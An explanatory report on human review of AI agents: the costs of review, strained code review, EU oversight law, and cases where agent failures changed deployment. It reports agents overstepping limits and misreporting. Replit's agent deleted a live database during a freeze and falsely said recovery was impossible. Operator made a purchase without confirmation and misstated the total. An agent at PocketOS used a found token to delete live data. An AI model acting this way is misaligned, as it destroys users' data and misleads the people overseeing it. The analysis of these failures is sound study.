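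Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers use) themselves, because the check can make mistakes. If one production command in 10,000 would cause $1 million of damage, and the check misses 11% of such commands, as it did in the tester study, the remaining risk averages $11 per command. A reviewer who catches half of what the check missed saves $5.50 per review on average, slightly more than the review's $5 cost. A reviewer who catches only 5%, as the testers did, saves about 57 cents. Anthropic's advice therefore makes sense only if people review production changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed prompts.

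Some users supervise agents more closely when the stakes are higher. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns the automatic mode off for live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Zhou reviews each response personally when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Magnussen configured the check not to approve emails or chat messages, which are hard to take back. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more satisfied and more careful than most.

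### Review as a bottleneck

An agent that stops less often produces more work for somebody to review. The best evidence of the effects comes from a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

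Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

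The company's pull requests more than tripled, partly because it had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
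| Approved by a person without comment | 50% | 50% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a human comment still rose by roughly two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because agents wrote much more code than people could keep up with.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The data can't show whether this is because the AI reviewers did the job well enough, because the lost human reviews had never caught much, or because the harm takes longer to appear. Neither measure captures a defect nobody has noticed or code that becomes hard to maintain.

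The company's results are probably better than average, because it placed no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, show a similar strain elsewhere. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Faros AI found 98% more merged pull requests on teams that used AI heavily, but also 91% more review time and 9% more bugs.

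*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes an extreme response by the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review. Other developers argue that a person must remain responsible for every merge, or at least review selected concerns.

Human stages other than review can also hold up the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately. Using all three types of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone) raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by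 30%.

The comparison between 180% and 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, the model becomes

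Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human work that turns it into a release, and Y is the output. All three start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H doesn't change, Y rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the company also increases the human work by half, Y rises by 80%. This is a simplified illustration of their model, but it shows why hiring another reviewer or release manager may help more than buying a better coding agent.

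The explanation is plausible but not the only one. A developer may put more changes into each release, in which case the gain is larger than 30%. There may also be little demand for more software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on several marketplaces but no increase in total use.

### When delegation pays

Whether handing a task to an agent saves money depends on how long the agent's work takes to review. Suppose a developer who costs $90 an hour could make a change by hand in two hours, for $180, without introducing an error. Briefing an agent takes ten minutes ($15). The agent costs $19, roughly what the company studied by He and colleagues spent on Claude Code per pull request in April 2026.

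The agent gets 80% of changes right. If a review catches a mistake, the developer discards the agent's change and makes it by hand. If reviews always caught mistakes, delegating would cost less than doing the work by hand as long as reviewing took less than about 73 minutes. But reviewers miss some mistakes, and they miss more when they hurry. The table shows the average cost per change for assumed catch rates and three possible costs of a missed mistake. Doing the work by hand costs $180 in every column.

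| Review | Mistakes caught | A missed mistake costs $200 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | $74 | $234 | $1,034 |
| 5 minutes | 20% | $81 | $209 | $849 |
| 20 minutes | 60% | $102 | $166 | $486 |
| 1 hour | 90% | $160 | $176 | $256 |

When mistakes cost little, it is best to delegate without review. When a mistake costs $1,000, delegation is worthwhile only with a proper review, and delegating with a five-minute skim is worse than doing the work by hand. When a mistake costs $5,000, the developer shouldn't delegate. Two of the practitioners interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues had reached that conclusion for complex or specialised tasks, where writing the code themselves was faster than checking the agent's.

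A better agent saves money mainly by needing less review. If it got 95% of changes right, the cheapest option in the $1,000 column would be a five-minute review, at about $83, half the previous minimum. If a mistake cost $5,000, delegation would save money for the first time, costing about $157 with an hour's review.

The calculation also shows that if reviewers get twice as much work and no extra time, a team that used to spend 20 minutes on each change has only ten. Each change still looks cheaper on paper because the review costs less, but the losses from missed mistakes appear later, perhaps in another department's budget.

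### Legal duties to keep a person involved

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, whatever the cost to the company. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice problems, override their output and stop them. The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

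These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough if there is time to intervene. But for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

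The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Adding an employee who approves whatever the system recommends may therefore not be enough to satisfy the law. In California, a licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make any decision to deny insurance cover on the ground that care isn't medically necessary, though an agent can prepare the case.

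Safety rules can be harder to meet than a requirement for human approval. One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues needed two people to evaluate each code review. It had also built agents that assess the risks of malfunctions. Safety-related use required documented limits on the agents' behaviour, which the company couldn't provide because the agents' output varies.

Liability gives companies a reason to supervise agents even where no rule requires it. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A shop whose agent agrees to a bad deal may therefore have to honour it. It is much less clear how courts will divide the loss between the shop and the company that built the agent.

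### Whether organisational change sets the pace

Reviewers, lawyers and old procedures all slow the effect of better agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that this is true of AI in general. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

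In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

Evidence from software development mostly supports them. Releases rose much less than commits, and the company that set out to double its output took ten months to do so, even with unlimited access to AI tools. AI had the largest effects on developers who had used it for months.

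The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, makes the strongest case against this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the 2025 essay. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while the essay looks mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals and courts. People can also start using AI without waiting for their institution. Hospitals took years to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

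A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision, so widespread use doesn't show that institutions have stopped mattering. But the software company gives the reply some support. Within months of setting its target, it had AI systems reviewing more of its code than people did, rather than waiting until it had enough reviewers. Its case shows that an organisation can remove a bottleneck quickly if it is willing to stop doing the work that causes it.

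Whether other companies follow depends on what happens to those that move first. If StrongDM can ship code that no person has read and its customers don't suffer, its competitors will find it hard to justify the cost of human review, but an expensive failure would give them a good reason to keep it. Companies whose mistakes are easy to reverse can try this with less risk, which is probably why software has changed faster than medicine.

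The reply is most convincing for AI companies. They understand the technology, face few rules about how they use it internally, and can put a new model to work before anyone else has it. The AI Futures Project expects this to speed up AI research so much that AI eventually helps overcome the other bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but report that in their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

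OpenAI's own records fall between the two positions. Its agents completed far more of the long research tasks without human help in October than in March, but they still needed help with most of them.

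## Cases in which a failure changed deployment

A public failure can also change how much an organisation lets its agents do. Some failures are documented well enough to trace what the agent was allowed to do, who was supposed to check it and how the organisation used it afterwards.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies, according to SaaStr, a community Lemkin runs for people who build software businesses.

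The agent could write code and run database commands, and the only check on it was an instruction, which makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't prevent it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Replit had no way of enforcing a freeze, and it used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

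The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. He recovered it himself and told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

News reports emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of why it acted, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups. The shared database is a better explanation, and engineers could verify it.

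Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Within 72 hours he had announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

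Use of Replit grew quickly after the incident. It had 50 million users by March 2026 (Bowden, 2026, *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*), and its $9 billion valuation was three times the previous one (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation*). *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that annualised revenue rose from $300 million at the end of 2025 to $525 million in April 2026. The incident didn't stop people from using Replit, though it might have grown even faster otherwise.

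Replit also began to give its agents more independence. In November 2026, it launched a product in which a group of agents works towards a goal, such as winning ten business customers, within a budget and limits that the user sets (Replit, 2026). In Replit's own example, the agents built a system for monitoring apps in two days on a budget of $3,000.

Lemkin also kept using Replit, though he had more reason than most customers to leave. According to SaaStr, by 2026 he was running his company with three people and more than 21 agents, including one built on Replit that sends marketing campaigns by itself. He recommends reviewing everything a new agent produces in its first 30 days before it goes out. He is not a disinterested customer, since Replit's executives appeared at his 2026 conference.

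### Operator's grocery order

OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, broke one of the company's own rules when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. His Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes the result. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

Fowler had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to his saved payment cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart and ordered eggs priced at $13.19. The total with the tip and fees was $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

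OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The approval prompt therefore seems to have depended on the agent identifying an action as one that needed approval. A card that required a code from Fowler's phone for each payment would have stopped the order regardless.

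OpenAI also said at launch that Operator would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. In this case, like the refund agent that misreads a 30-day return window as 90 days, Operator had no difficulty that would prompt a handover.

Fowler did catch another of Operator's mistakes. When he asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, it reported one at $13 a month. He thought this was too low, so he looked at the page and saw that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. He could check that claim before acting on it, whereas he learned of the egg order from his credit card app, after walking away from the computer.

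OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. AARP reports that the company's later agent in ChatGPT asks permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI moved the agent's abilities from a preview that cost $200 a month into a menu in ChatGPT, so more people could use them. It is unclear whether many did, since few people book rides or meals through agents.

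Rabanser and colleagues reasonably cite the Replit and Operator cases as examples of capable agents that proved unreliable, but both agents also had access they didn't need. Replit's agent could have built the app without access to live records, and Operator could have compared egg prices without a saved payment card.

### A second deleted database, at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company had separated its test system from its live one, and its founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent for a routine task in the test system. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. It found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting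 it took about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

The separation failed because the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the computer. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its design made the broadest one the easiest to create.

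Railway also had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, which kept data for 48 hours after a person deleted a volume from its website. The agent used an older route meant for software, which deleted the volume at once and made the backups look unavailable too. Railway had put its confirmation steps and delays on the website, but agents tend to use the routes built for scripts.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect cars. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, Cooper's team restored everything within half an hour. The disruption had lasted about 30 hours, so a large part of it probably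 came from not knowing that the data could be recovered. Lemkin nearly had the same problem.

Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, whichever of the two routes was used to delete them. It also delays deleting backups. These delays work like the one-hour hold on refunds. Railway is also reconsidering how it presents its tokens. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

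Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, and Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly. Both remained interested in agents. Crane told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish" and would use AI every day, but that people had built their tools for a human in the loop.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's incidents are harder to interpret because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times article about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to the article, engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers let the agent work without intervention and that such outages were "entirely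 foreseeable".

According to The Stack, Amazon replied that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy, because an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, and Amazon says nobody contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at its cloud business entirely false.

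The two accounts of the December outage agree more than their tone suggests. The agent acted with an engineer's permissions, which were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but a person would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so broad permissions may be riskier when an agent has them. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify whether this covers access by agents.

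In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, accessing their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

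Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in the AI-related incident, an engineer acted on inaccurate information. If that information came from an AI tool, the problem was over-reliance on the tool rather than a lack of oversight, because a human was in the loop and carried out the tool's mistake.

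A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had deleted the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected an overstatement or removed an embarrassing fact, and outsiders can't tell which. None of these reports describes Amazon cutting back its use of agents. But if senior engineers do have to approve more changes, they face a queue of changes to review, as reviewers elsewhere do.

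### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Commentators often cite the payments company Klarna as a business that replaced its staff with AI and then had to reverse the decision. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns and disputed payments, and Klarna estimated that it did the work of 700 full-time staff. It resolved a case in under two minutes on average, down from 11. Customers could still ask for a person.

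In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. It did not name a particular failure, and it kept using its AI assistant. That November, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved about $60 million.

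Klarna added people without withdrawing the AI, which looks more like a change of business strategy than a response to a breakdown. The company listed its shares in New York in September 2025, and investors were an audience for both the savings and the promise of better service. Its figures for how many employees' work the AI does are its own estimates, and they don't measure how many customers got the right answer. A chat may be short because the problem was solved or because the customer gave up.

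In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before the national workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the affected staff keep them.

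The failure here was mainly in the managers' estimate of the remaining work, whatever the quality of the bot's answers. A load of 2,000 calls a week, divided among 45 people working five days, is about nine calls per person per day. That is not many for somebody whose main job is answering phones, so the cuts might have been too deep even if the bot had removed every call the bank claimed.

The union provided an effective outside check because it had information from staff and a tribunal to take it to. The bank reversed its decision but did not turn against AI, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month.

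### Cruise's collision and its aftermath

Self-driving taxis have the longest public record of any autonomous system that gets occasional help from people. Their operators, like those of AI agents, have to work out how many people it takes to supervise many machines, though the taxis are not AI agents in the sense used here. Two operators, Cruise and Waymo, had very different histories in San Francisco.

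In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Remote staff could advise a car that was unsure what to do. Cruise said it had about one remote adviser for every 15 to 20 cars.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over because this is sensible after a minor collision. It all happened within seconds, too quickly for remote staff to help.

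The next day, Cruise's staff met regulators and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the car's first stop. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

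A law firm hired by Cruise found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no proof that staff had meant to deceive regulators in the meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise stopped all its driverless cars within days of losing the permits and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It later returned some cars to the road with human drivers. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. Cruise lost a year because of the collision while its main competitor kept expanding, though the collision didn't make General Motors' decision inevitable.

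### Waymo's record and its remote staff

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, publishes how far its cars drive and how often they crash. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how the company adjusts for the roads its cars use and for minor crashes that people don't report. The result for serious injuries is probably sound, because such injuries are hard to leave out of the records. Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than two deaths over that distance.

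In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from a car's software, which stays in control of the driving. By then Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

A few remote staff can support many cars only if the cars don't all need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff to confirm this. So many asked at once that the answers came late and cars blocked the streets. Waymo suspended its service, then changed the software to give cars more information about power cuts so they would need to ask less often.

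The average rate of human intervention is a poor guide to how many staff a company needs, because many requests can come at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all would keep 25 people busy. If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars need help every two minutes, those cars alone require 250 people. The same could happen at the refund desk if a courier lost a day's parcels and the agent escalated every complaint that followed.

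In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. It kept its permits and continued to expand.

### How driving differs from office work

Driving is in some ways a harder test than office work, because a car has to act within a fraction of a second and nobody can reverse an injury, while an agent that is unsure about a refund can delay the decision. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car too, but Cruise's car did its worst damage after it had stopped, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked traffic.

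Reliability is easier to measure in driving than in office work because the task hardly changes. Waymo's cars do much the same job millions of times, so the company can measure rare failures and test new software against old situations. An office agent may compare suppliers in the morning and rewrite a contract in the afternoon, and its work seldom has an obvious human standard like crashes per million miles.

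The rules for self-driving taxis and office agents differ even more. A self-driving taxi needs a permit, and federal rules require companies to report serious crashes. Regulators could take Cruise off the road in a day. Office agents usually need no permit, although some uses carry legal duties of oversight. If a company's own agent loses a customer's data, the company may not have to tell anyone but that customer. Replit and Railway made their changes after public complaints, without orders from a regulator.

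### Candour, and the failures nobody reports

Replit admitted its failure at once and grew, while Cruise withheld part of the story and lost its permits, but the two cases differ in more than candour. Lemkin got his data back, while the pedestrian in the Cruise case was seriously injured, and no official could have suspended Replit. Waymo is a closer comparison for Cruise, but candour isn't the only difference there either, because Waymo's known failures before 2026 were less serious than the dragging.

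A company's candour about a failure probably matters most when somebody needs the information to decide whether the system may keep operating. Cruise's regulators had to judge whether its cars were safe, and after October 2023 they could no longer rely on the company's account. Amazon's customers didn't have to make that kind of decision about Kiro, and the dispute over its role had no visible effect on them. Experiments show that an explanation can restore users' trust in a system that hasn't earned it, so Replit's separate databases were a better reason for users to return than its apology.

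An honest account of a failure also helps other companies, because one incident is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail in a particular way. Anyone who reads Railway's description can check their own computers for overly broad tokens without first knowing how often agents misuse them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends a reporting system for agents' failures like the one in aviation, where crews can report mistakes in confidence. Each report would record what kind of reliability failure had occurred.

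These cases can't show how common such failures are. Fowler had a newspaper column, Lemkin had a large following, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. A small business that lost the same data might tell only its cloud provider. If one in 100,000 of Replit's 50 million users lost a live database, there would be 500 such losses, and newspapers would probably describe only a few. People also rarely write about agents that finish their work without trouble.

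Even a reporting system like aviation's would not fix this, because voluntary reports include only the failures people choose to report. Calculating incident rates would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempted, much as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive.
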